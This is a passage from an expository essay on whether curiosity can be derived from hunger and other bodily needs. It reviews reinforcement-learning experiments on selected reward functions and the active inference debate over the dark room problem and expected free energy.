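Here R is the set of reward functions available to the agent A, P is the probability distribution over worlds, and W is a world drawn from P. The history h is everything that happens when A lives in W and learns from the reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over worlds and histories.

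R must include a reward function that copies fitness, so by definition the best function in R can't do worse than that copy. The experiments show how much better the best function does and what it rewards.

Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a coarse grid of values, with no mutation or inheritance. Their search can therefore show which reward functions selection would favour, but not how a population would evolve them.

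### The hungry-thirsty world

In the first experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with walls dividing it into four rooms joined by gaps. One corner always had food and another always had water. Their locations varied between worlds but stayed fixed during a life. Eating removed hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10 per cent at each step.

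The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of giving these four situations values between −1 and 1. The best was:

| | Hungry | Just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Not thirsty | −0.01 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best one that simply copied fitness also penalized thirst. Performance peaked when a hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 at each step on which it was also thirsty. Under some other functions, the agents avoided thirst far more of the time but didn't eat often enough.

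The search had produced thirst in a world where water had no value of its own. An agent rewarded only for meals has to discover that a drink makes a meal possible several steps later, and Q-learning, the method these agents used, is slow to pass credit for the meal back to the drink. The penalty for thirst gives immediate feedback. Thirst is the standard example of a basic motive, and it appears here because learners that have it eat more. Curiosity might appear for the same reason.

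Among the rewards that copied fitness, one that gave a positive amount for a meal and zero otherwise did very poorly. Adding a small penalty for each hungry step helped, although subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues think the penalty helped because the agent's starting estimates are close to zero for every action. The estimate for any action the agent has tried soon falls below zero, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Of everything in these experiments, this comes closest to deriving exploration from hunger alone, because the agent needs no interest in anything new.

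### Opening boxes before they contain food

The second experiment used the same grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box held prey. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step. The agent could eat during that step, and then the prey escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Each meal again added one point of fitness and removed hunger for one step.

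In one version, there was food in the closed boxes throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The reward could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes, but not on where the agent was. Out of 54,000 functions, these were the best:

| Agent | Boxes | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
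| Just eaten | Both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten | One open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food appeared only in the second half of its life, a hungry agent lost 0.05 in reward on most steps but only 0.01 when it had just opened a box. Opening a box was therefore the most rewarding thing it could do in the first half, although it had never found food in one. It learned the way to the boxes, and when the food arrived at step 10,000, it started eating at nearly its full rate. Agents whose reward most closely matched fitness only began learning at that point that opening boxes leads to food.

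The selected reward also led to a better routine. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so the best plan is to go back and forth between them. Agents with the selected reward did this, while those rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

Singh and colleagues call this behaviour play and exploration, but "curiosity" describes it only loosely. After a few thousand steps, the agent has nothing left to learn from opening an empty box, yet it keeps doing so. This resembles Harlow's monkeys taking apart a familiar puzzle more than a rat exploring a new maze. The reward for opening boxes was also larger when they held food throughout. In that version, the agent opens a box one step before eating, so the reward for opening is more like an aid to learning than a taste for play.

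### A selected reward for doing something different

Behavior in a third simulated world comes closer to curiosity. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when it was on the same square. It planned with a learned model of the world, but the model used only what the agent could perceive at that moment, so the agent had no record of which corridors it had just checked.

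The reward was a weighted sum of two features:

reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second feature is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago. The search chose the weights a and b.

An agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. An agent that moved at random ate about 61 worms. With the best weights, the agent ate about 409, because it kept going through the corridors systematically. Those weights were selected only for how much the agent ate, but its reward came mostly from doing something it hadn't done recently, which had a weight of 0.989, compared with 0.147 for eating.

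### A remedy for a learner's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain why the best reward can differ so much from fitness. Real agents have limited learning time, memory and foresight. An agent that pursues fitness directly will fail where these limits matter, but a different reward can help it compensate. The agent in the corridors can't remember where it has looked, and a reward for doing something different partly makes up for that.

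They tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent moved through the same three corridors, but it could now always see the worm. Reaching the worm took a plan of up to eight steps. An agent that planned fewer steps was often too far away to connect any action with reaching the worm, so a reward for eating gave it no guidance there. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mixture of the same two features.

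An agent that didn't plan acted at random whatever its reward. At intermediate planning depths, the selected reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning. At depths of eight or more, it gave no advantage, because an agent rewarded only for worms already behaved perfectly.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, so an agent without limits would gain nothing from any reward other than the designer's own objective. They also compared agents in the version with hidden worms. The agent with the selected reward ate about 7.5 worms per 100 steps in the long run. An agent that had no reward for novelty, but kept track of where the worm might be and planned accordingly, ate about 11.5. This agent also explored, since it had to look into corridors to find worms, but it didn't spend steps on corridors it knew to be empty. The selected reward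 also encourages actions that can't help find worms, such as walking into a wall the agent hasn't walked into lately, which may account for some of the difference.

If the conjecture is right, curiosity makes up for not being able to work out the value of information, so the traveller who plans tomorrow's breakfast needs less curiosity the better she plans. Too much could even harm a good planner, who might use her skill to find novelty and miss meals as a result. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. They argue that if we fully understood the causes and probabilities in the world, we would do best to want only descendants. Because we don't, we do better when evolution makes us want things like food and sex directly.

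No animal is close to that condition. Even an agent that would eventually learn the best behaviour makes mistakes first, and these affect its fitness, which depends on its whole life. For the same reason, a temporary aid won't replace a lasting motive. Engineers sometimes add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Their influence disappears as the agent learns. In the world where food came late, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its influence had lasted until the boxes contained food.

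### Which kind of curiosity is useful

The claim that curiosity helps a limited learner doesn't specify what the learner should be curious about. In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared six reward signals in simulated worlds. Novelty rewards visits to places the agent has seldom been, surprise rewards outcomes the agent thought unlikely, and information gain rewards changes to the agent's model of the world. A simple version of empowerment rewards being in places with many predictable options. Of the two less familiar signals, one rewards varied and unlikely paths, and the other rewards reaching places that are hard to get to from elsewhere.

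Each world had 100 places, linked by corridors and rooms. Some worlds had a "sink", a room that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. Others had a "source", from which the agent could jump to many distant places, or a room where actions had random results. Neutral worlds had none of these, and mixed worlds had all of them. The agents received only their curiosity signal, and the researchers measured how quickly they found every place, how accurate their models became and how evenly they spread their visits.

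They then matched each objective with a practical test, in which they hid an ordinary reward and timed how long the agents took to reach it. In 135 further kinds of world, the averages came out as follows:

| Objective | Matching test | Best single signal |
|---|---|---|
| Find every place | Reward present from the start | Information gain |
| Build an accurate model | Reward appears late, agent told where | Information gain |
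| Visit all places evenly | Reward appears late, agent not told | Novelty |

How well novelty worked as a signal depended on the structure of the world. In worlds with a sink, agents seeking novelty found new places fastest, because those seeking surprise or information tried every action and kept falling in. But agents seeking novelty built poor models of worlds with a source, since a good model required going back to the same room many times. Novelty was among the best signals for finding every place when the researchers arranged most of the places in a line, but among the worst when they arranged the same number in a branching tree, because the agents hurried towards new places and missed side branches.

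Once they knew the world, agents seeking surprise spent much of their time in the room with random results, which kept surprising them as white noise on a television would. Agents seeking empowerment did badly throughout because they expected little control in unknown places and so stayed in known ones. Gruaz and colleagues point out that empowerment's inventors meant it for agents that already know how their world works.

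An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on every objective in every kind of world. This makes it plausible that selection would favor a similar mixture, which roughly matches the behavior of animals that look at new things and lose interest once they know them. But the result also makes the evolutionary explanation harder to test. If nearly any signal is best in some world, a biologist can explain whatever curiosity an animal shows by supposing that its ancestors lived in a world that favored it. Brown's complaint about circular explanations applies here too, unless someone measures the ancestral environment independently.

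The simulated agents had perfect memory and planned efficiently, so the ranking might change for learners with the limits that Sorg and colleagues describe. Exploring also couldn't hurt the agents, as it could an animal. The only agent without curiosity in the comparison acted at random, so the study doesn't show that an agent with any of these signals would do better than one that calculated how to search for food.

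### Rewards that change during a life

Trying every reward function is infeasible outside very small worlds, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes, so researchers went on to look for shortcuts. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh adjust the reward function step by step during the agent's lifetime, in whichever direction improves the agent's performance on the designer's objective.

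This moves the outer search within a single lifetime, which suggests another way curiosity could come from needs. An animal might be born with only hunger, thirst and a mechanism that strengthens whatever internal rewards have led to better feeding. It could then acquire a lasting reward for novelty. Unlike an ordinary learned association, this reward wouldn't fade after a few trips that found no food. However, animals explore very soon after birth, which counts against this idea as much as it does against Hull's theory.

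Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, doubts that one objective such as fitness can explain how people come by their goals. He accepts that natural selection produced biological intelligence, but thinks that in practice this says little about the principles behind intelligent behaviour. He asks instead how an agent could choose its own goals, and proposes that it should prefer those where it expects to do better than its current estimate:

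appeal of a goal = value the agent would obtain − value it now estimates

If the agent estimates the value of pursuing a goal at 0.3 but could get 0.8, the goal's appeal is 0.5. Once the agent has learned to reach the goal, its estimate rises to 0.8 and the appeal drops to zero, so it looks for another goal. Similarly, someone who has solved a maze doesn't usually want to walk the same route again. Gershman argues that such an agent would keep learning indefinitely, and that it could use the prediction errors it already computes for ordinary learning. The difficulty is that the agent has to anticipate where its own estimates are too low.

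Survival plays a smaller role in this proposal. An agent that can choose its own rewards might choose to find everything wonderful, and Gershman remarks that an agent that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't live long. Selection would then remove fatal goals and leave the agent to choose its other goals. But the agent needs a rule for choosing them, and in an animal the obvious candidate for the source of that rule is again selection.

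### Evolutionary function and mechanism

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had begun its migration on a particular night in late August. One answer is that the days had shortened and a cold air mass had arrived. Another is that warblers eat insects, and those that stayed for the winter starved. Mayr called the first kind of cause proximate and the second ultimate. Both are true, and the bird can migrate without knowing the second. Two years later, Niko Tinbergen similarly distinguished among the mechanism that produces a behaviour, its survival value, its development in the individual and its history in the species.

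Singh and colleagues' two searches correspond to this distinction. Fitness explains why the agent has a reward for opening boxes, and the reward explains why it opens one now. Gruaz and colleagues distinguish the "Why" of curiosity from the "What". A motive like this reward, or like the toddler's interest in kitchen cupboards, can exist because it aided survival and still operate when the agent needs nothing.

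The outer search produced thirst in the hungry-thirsty world, just as it produced the reward for opening boxes in the other world. On this account, selection produced hunger, thirst and curiosity alike, and curiosity doesn't derive from hunger. Singh and colleagues say that these motives differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success, and that even sex merely predicts such success. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* counts hunger as extrinsic because a hungry agent acts for the sake of food, but that difference doesn't make hunger the source of curiosity.

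Fitness also differs from survival. Selection favours reproduction, so a salmon that dies after spawning can still be fit. The simulated animals in Singh and colleagues' experiments could not die, since each lived for a fixed number of steps and hunger did it no damage. "Survival" therefore only loosely describes what these searches selected for. In a world with predators, the best reward for novelty might be much weaker.

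### Did the designers build the answer in?

The search could only choose among features that the researchers had supplied. In the corridor world there were two, one of which measured how long ago the agent had last done a particular thing. Singh and colleagues chose it because they expected systematic exploration to help. A critic can fairly say that the search found curiosity because they had already included it among the possible rewards.

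They didn't decide how much doing something different would count, though. Its weight could have come out as zero or negative, and the feature brought no benefit to agents with enough foresight. In the boxes world, some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time than the best one did, and those agents ate less as a result. The experiments therefore support the claim that if an animal's brain already registers novelty, selection will often attach some reward to it.

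How a brain comes to register novelty is a separate question, but selection may have had such a signal to work with, since an animal that gets used to harmless sounds must already treat new and old ones differently. A search can also cover more reward functions than those built from a list of two features. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) reports evolving reward functions written as small computer programs and finding some that improved learning over the natural reward for the task. This gives the designers less influence over the result, although they still choose what the programs can measure and which worlds the agents live in.

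The worlds influence the result more than the features do. Early practice at opening boxes is worthwhile because the boxes start out empty and later fill with food. A reward for opening them would have been useless if they had stayed empty, and a distraction if the food had been lying in the open.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use reward to specify what they want, not how to achieve it, because an agent may collect the reward for an intermediate step and never reach the goal. Metoyer's agents did this with the key. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for anyone who writes rewards by hand. Their own rewards worked because a long search had discarded thousands that didn't, and natural selection has been discarding unsuccessful rewards for far longer.

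### What a selected motive does when it is useless

Singh and colleagues' agents stay full for only one step after eating, so nobody has observed how they behave when they are well fed for a long time. But the corridor agent gets the same reward for doing something different whether or not it is hungry, so that reward would still work in an agent that was never hungry. In the boxes world, the agents spent half their lives on an activity that did not relieve hunger.

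The corridor agent's weights imply that it would also give up food for novelty. Suppose it could either eat a worm by repeating an action it took two steps ago or do something it hasn't done for 100 steps. Eating the worm would earn a reward of 0.147 + 0.989 × 0.5, or about 0.64, and the other action would earn about 0.98. If only the next reward counted, the agent would leave the worm. It seldom faces this choice in its own world, because a new worm never appears where it has just eaten. It would make the sacrifice if someone moved it to a world for which selection hadn't prepared it. A laboratory monkey that gives up water for advance information may be in the same situation.

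Whether such an agent stops exploring when there is nothing useful left to learn depends on the reward signal that selection has favored. The corridor agent would never stop checking the corridors, even with no worms left, because any action becomes attractive again after a rest. An agent that seeks novelty, as Gruaz and colleagues define it, would also keep visiting every place in turn. An agent that seeks information gain loses its motive to explore once its model is accurate and then wanders at random, but by then it has learned much that it will never use.

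## Active inference and the dark room objection

Active inference is a theory of behaviour based on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed. Natural selection can give an animal hunger and curiosity as separate motives, but the free energy principle traces both to the avoidance of surprise. Critics object that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there.

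### Surprise and survival

In this theory, an agent has a generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how the hidden state of the world produces what the agent senses. The model assigns each possible observation a probability p, and the observation's surprise is −ln p. If a woman's model assigns light a probability of 0.95 and darkness 0.05 during her waking hours, light has a surprise of 0.05 and darkness 3.0. For a cave beetle, the figures might be reversed.

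A living thing can survive in only a few of the conditions it might encounter. A living trout is nearly always in water, so being out of water is improbable for a trout and has high surprise. Friston reasons that an animal that keeps its average surprise low will stay within the conditions in which its kind can live. The probabilities in its model therefore work as preferences. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of prior beliefs that work this way and that an animal can inherit. Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for approaching a set point, whereas an active inference agent expects to be at the set point and acts to fulfill that expectation.

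To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would usually have to consider every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. It minimises something easier to compute instead, the variational free energy:

free energy = surprise + error in the agent's beliefs about hidden causes

The error is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Better perception reduces the error, and action reduces the surprise by changing what the agent observes.

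### The two terms of expected free energy

An agent that is choosing what to do has to score observations it hasn't made yet. In 2015, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, in *Active inference and epistemic value*, proposed that it minimises its expected free energy. For a plan π, this is

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s|π))]

Here o is a future observation, s is the hidden state of the world, and Q stands for the agent's beliefs. The agent's preferences give o the probability p̃(o), and E is the average over what the agent expects to observe if it follows the plan. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, in this case how far the agent's beliefs after the observation would be from its beliefs before it.

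The first, pragmatic term is small when the plan leads to preferred observations, such as a full stomach. The second, epistemic term is the expected information gain. It is subtracted, so plans from which the agent would learn more get lower scores. The agent favours plans with low scores.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that the same quantity equals risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the distance between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the hidden state. For example, an agent that tries to reduce ambiguity will switch on a lamp before looking for its keys.

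Both terms are measured in nats, so the designer doesn't have to set a separate weight for information. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) say in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* that this shared unit balances the terms automatically. But the designer still decides how strongly the agent prefers food, which determines how much food the agent will give up to learn something.

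### Looking at the cue first

The standard demonstration uses a T-shaped maze with four positions. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, the agent starts in the middle and doesn't know which of the two arms holds the reward. A cue at the fourth position shows which arm it is. Once the agent enters an arm, it has to stay there.

Some invented numbers show how the two terms work. Suppose the good arm provides food 90 per cent of the time and the bad arm 10 per cent. The agent's preferences assign probabilities of 0.80 to finding food, 0.16 to being outside the arms, and 0.04 to finding an arm empty. The surprises are then 0.22, 1.83 and 3.22, respectively.

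An agent that goes straight into an arm has an even chance of food, so its pragmatic term is 1.72, the average of 0.22 and 3.22. The term for going to the cue is slightly worse, at 1.83, because there is no food there. But the cue reveals which of the two equally likely arms is the good one, which provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. Looking in one arm provides only 0.37 nats, since the good arm is sometimes empty and the bad one sometimes has food.

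| Move | Pragmatic term | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm without looking at the cue | 1.72 | 0.37 | 1.35 |
| Go to the cue | 1.83 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| Then enter the arm it indicates | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Or stay at the cue | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |

So the agent looks at the cue and then fetches the food, and simulated agents do the same. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, the agent goes to the cue first under either of two versions of the theory. In *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, an agent that repeats the task stops visiting the cue once it is sure where the food is.

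Without the epistemic term, an agent that considered only its next move would skip the cue, because entering an arm has a pragmatic cost of 1.72 and visiting the cue has one of 1.83. An agent that plans both moves doesn't need the term. Going to the cue and then to the arm it indicates has a total pragmatic cost of about 2.4, compared with about 3.4 for entering an arm at once and staying there. The difference is the value of the cue's information, so hunger and the ability to plan two moves are enough to send the agent to the cue. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* points out that agents with no notion of their own uncertainty have no incentive to look, but a hungry agent that can represent its uncertainty does have one. Because the information in the maze is useful for getting food, the maze can't show whether the epistemic term makes an agent curious.

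### A dark, silent room

Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that surprise depends on the agent's model, which creates a dilemma. If the model only records how often each sensation occurs, the agent is least surprised when its sensations never change, so it should go to the nearest dark room and stay there. If the agent can have any model at all, some model will make any given behaviour unsurprising, and the theory rules nothing out.

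Friston, the physicist, replies that a dark room is unsurprising only to an agent whose model predicts darkness. Some cave animals have such a model, and they live in the dark. People expect a varied world, so a dark room surprises them and they leave. Sensations in the room vary very little, but a living thing minimises its average surprise under its own model, which is different from minimising how much its sensations vary.

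Thornton illustrates the other half of the dilemma with four camera robots at a football match. Each has a pink blob in the corner of its picture and tries to reduce its own surprise. The first has a model of light and solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the edge of the blob. The second expects pictures to consist of blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders about until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth has a model of football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees. Friston answers that selection would keep the robot whose model has the lowest average surprise in that environment. The philosopher Clark objects that many species live in the same wood, each suited to it in its own way. He also thinks an explanation must include how an agent with those particular expectations arose.

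Clark's point applies to curiosity. On Friston's account, a woman leaves the dark room because she expects a varied life, and that expectation comes from how her ancestors lived and what she has learned. This is the evolutionary explanation again, with the selected motive described as an expectation instead of a reward. It may well be correct, but if so, Friston's principle only provides a notation for curiosity that selection already explains.

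Leaving a dark room doesn't require curiosity. A man who expects light and company could leave it for his own living room and stay there for the rest of his life. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates the question of why animals avoid impoverished surroundings from the question of why they look for new ones. *The Problems with Prediction* similarly describes the dark room problem as a cluster of concerns, only one of which is about exploration.

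Many writers on active inference think the dark room objection has been answered. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that expected free energy "elegantly solves" the problem, because people don't expect to be in a dark room for long, although a bat might. When the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection in a recent book, a review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* likewise answered that surprise is always relative to a model. These replies explain why people avoid dark rooms, which is the easier of the two questions.

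### The exchange of 2020

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone argue that Friston's answer works but gives up too much. They criticize predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's basic aim is to reduce errors in its predictions.

Hunger would not necessarily drive people out of the dark room, because it is easy to predict there. The philosopher Colin Klein pointed out that someone lying in the room could correctly predict getting hungrier and then dying. Hunger gives her a reason to leave only if she predicts that she will be fed and keeps predicting it as the evidence against it mounts. Otherwise she could remove the error by changing her prediction, which is easier than finding food. Sun and Firestone doubt that any prediction about eating is so resistant to evidence, since people who are fasting or on hunger strike seem to revise theirs.

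Sun and Firestone's main complaint is that predictions about oneself can explain anything. They recall that the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement, said people talk to themselves because they reinforce themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that the word "reinforcement" then explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger there has the same fault. The claim is false if people don't make such predictions, and trivially true if a suitable prediction is available for every action. Brown had made much the same complaint about the curiosity drive.

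In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that the predictions have to be optimistic. An animal in a famine still expects adequate blood sugar, and this makes it forage. Some of these expectations are innate and held with great confidence. Others come from habit or from other people, and a hunger striker's ideals can temporarily outweigh his bodily expectations. They insist that this is testable, because once one has specified an organism's body, its surroundings and the conditions it needs to survive, everything else must follow from minimising prediction error over the long term.

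That is a clear commitment to deriving curiosity from maintenance motives. Sun and Firestone test it with a thought experiment in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Every expectation about staying alive is met there, yet people would probably not stay, just as the fed mice kept leaving home for the maze. The theory can explain their leaving if they also expect to see friends and go hiking, but those expectations are then ordinary desires under another name.

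Van de Cruys and colleagues mention one expectation that looks more like curiosity. They say agents are drawn to situations where they expect to reduce their errors faster than usual, which makes rich surroundings more attractive than dark ones. Such an agent would leave the Homeostatic Room. But this attraction is a motive to learn, and the researchers don't show that it follows from the conditions for staying alive.

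Sun and Firestone also observe that people often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash. If her prediction worked as a goal, it would make her drink more. A defender of predictive processing could reply that only some predictions act as preferences, and the formula for expected free energy does separate preferences, p̃, from beliefs, Q. This reply answers the example, but it comes close to restoring the distinction between desire and belief that predictive processing was meant to remove.

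In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues give the reply most relevant to curiosity. They argue that an agent trying to minimise long-term surprise has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it should leave the dark room and explore, even if this increases surprise for a while. They add that expected free energy already contains this trade-off, and that its epistemic terms arise naturally from the mathematics.

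The first part of the reply is the usual argument for instrumental exploration, except that the agent explores to secure predictability instead of food. The argument works only if the agent will need what it learns. If an agent could stay safely in a fully equipped room for life, nothing it learned outside would make the room more predictable. Sun and Firestone ask whether the long term means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and they mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. The patient won't live to benefit from better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework that generates testable hypotheses, and don't expect anyone to prove or falsify the framework itself.

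In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein had earlier argued that the principle might avoid the dark room objection only as a highly idealised, and therefore literally false, model. In a comment on the 2020 exchange, Klein adds that a theory can fit behaviour without describing how brains produce it.

Foresight alone won't make an agent leave a room that will stay safe for the agent's whole life, but the epistemic term will, because it rewards information whether or not the information reduces later surprise. Friston's derivation of curiosity therefore depends on whether that term follows from the aim of avoiding surprise.

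### Where the epistemic term comes from

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the term does not arise naturally. All three also co-wrote the reply by Seth and colleagues, which cites their paper but still says that the term does.

The usual argument for expected free energy is that living things minimise free energy, so an agent must expect its own plans to minimise free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues ask what the free energy of a future observation is. They take the ordinary formula and average it over the observations that the agent expects. They call the result the free energy of the future, and it differs from expected free energy in one place:

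free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The upper formula uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, as ordinary free energy does. The lower one uses its beliefs beforehand. Subtracting the lower from the upper leaves E[ln Q(s|o) − ln Q(s|π)], which is the expected information gain. So

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

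and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is present "by construction".

In the T-maze, if the agent draws correct conclusions from what it sees, the free energy of the future equals the value in the pragmatic column of the table. An agent that minimised this quantity one move at a time would ignore the cue.

Millidge and colleagues say that such an agent would explore as little as possible, because the formula can be split so that the information gain appears with a plus sign. This seems too strong. If the agent's inferences are exact and its preferences have the form Millidge and colleagues assume for expected free energy, the other part contains the same gain with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The agent is then indifferent to information it can't use, as Good's theorem allows. But indifference is enough for their argument, since a curious agent would want that information.

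They also show that expected free energy doesn't limit surprise the way ordinary free energy does. Ordinary free energy is never below surprise, so an agent that reduces it far enough must also reduce surprise. Expected free energy is normally below expected surprise. At the cue, for example, expected free energy is 1.14 and expected surprise is 1.83. An agent can therefore reduce expected free energy by learning more, without making its observations any less surprising.

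*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) later supported the technical point. It works out the expected value of future free energy and notes that the literature's standard definition of "expected free energy" is a different expression.

### Attempts to repair the derivation

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement objective, in which the agent minimises the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it desires. An information gain term follows from this objective and doesn't have to be added separately. But matching a desired future can mean giving up something the agent prefers. If its preferences give food a probability of 0.80, an agent that is certain of food would match them better by sometimes going without. Millidge and colleagues note that their formula also draws the agent towards places where it is less sure what it will observe.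 A designer who chooses this objective therefore builds in some exploration.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that planning with expected free energy can be a case of minimising ordinary free energy. The agent's model has to contain both its preferences and "epistemic priors". With the right priors, the free energy equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term. This answers the complaint that active inference needs one quantity for perceiving and an unrelated one for planning.

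The theorem doesn't show that an agent that wants to stay alive must be curious. It uses epistemic priors chosen to yield expected free energy, and nothing about blood sugar or body temperature requires those priors. Roughly speaking, the agent starts with a bias towards informative plans. An agent without that bias could minimise the free energy of its own model equally well.

Other theorists start from the physics of systems that maintain a steady state while exchanging energy with their surroundings, and derive expected free energy as a special case of a different quantity. Millidge and colleagues answer that these theorists then have to justify minimising that quantity. The fact that different versions of the theory all send the agent to the cue in the T-maze does not help either, because a hungry agent that planned two moves ahead would also go there.

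In their 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues classify the free energy principle as a variation on maximising the variety of an agent's future actions and states. This places it among theories in which exploration is the goal and meeting bodily needs is a means to it, whereas Friston set out to show the reverse. If the epistemic term is an independent part of the formula, their reading is at least as natural as Friston's.

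### Preferences learned from experience

A designer could let the agent learn its preferences instead of writing curiosity into them. Kim and colleagues did this with a simulated agent that has arms and a sense of touch. The agent learns a "self-prior", a statistical model of what it usually senses, from experience. When they then put a sticker on its left arm, the touch didn't match its past experience of a bare arm, and it reached for the sticker with its right hand, although it got no reward for reaching.

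The agent's formula suggests that it was not curious about the sticker, although infants reach for things in this way and an observer might call it curious. Kim and colleagues gave the formula separate terms for the observations the agent needs for survival, for information gain, and for sensations that can vary without danger, such as touch on the arm. The self-prior covers the last of these and makes the agent restore what it is used to. Kim and colleagues classify this motive as homeostatic and closest to what other researchers call familiarity-driven. Presumably an agent that had worn a sticker all its life would reach for its arm when the sticker fell off.

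The experiment therefore shows how an agent's maintenance motives can acquire a new set point from experience. It does not explain exploration, because a preference for the familiar would make an agent in a strange maze go home. Any motive to explore the maze would have to come from the information gain term, which Kim and colleagues kept in the formula.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, let an agent develop preferences in a version of Frozen Lake with no reward. The agent first learned from random play how the lake worked. It then started with no preference for any state and came to prefer those it had experienced. It settled in a small part of the lake when the tiles stayed the same, but when the researchers kept rearranging them, its preferences remained uncertain and it kept exploring.

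Sajid and colleagues suggest that exploring can become an agent's main behaviour if it satisfies preferences the agent has learned in an uncertain world. This is a plausible account of how experience strengthens curiosity. But their agent also minimised expected free energy, so it had a motive to gain information before it had learned any preferences.

### Three tests on an expected free energy agent

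An agent that minimises expected free energy will explore when its needs are met. In the Homeostatic Room, its body is already in the state it expects. If going out doesn't endanger that state, the pragmatic term favours no action over another. The epistemic term then determines what the agent does, so it goes to look at whatever it is uncertain about.

The agent will also give up food for information it can't use. Suppose the T-maze contains a card whose hidden side has a colour unrelated to food, and the agent's model treats that colour as one more unknown fact about the world. A certain meal scores 0.22. Turning over the card scores 1.83 minus the information gained, which is ln n for n equally likely colours. With five colours the two scores are equal. With six, the card scores lower, so the agent turns it over instead of eating. This calculation covers only the next move, and an agent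 that could eat now and look later would have no reason to miss the meal.

The example also gives the theory some of the content that Sun and Firestone found lacking. The limit of five colours comes from the agent's preferences, because 0.80 is five times 0.16. If experimenters could measure an animal's preferences from its other choices, they could predict how much food it would give up for a given amount of information, and the prediction could be wrong.

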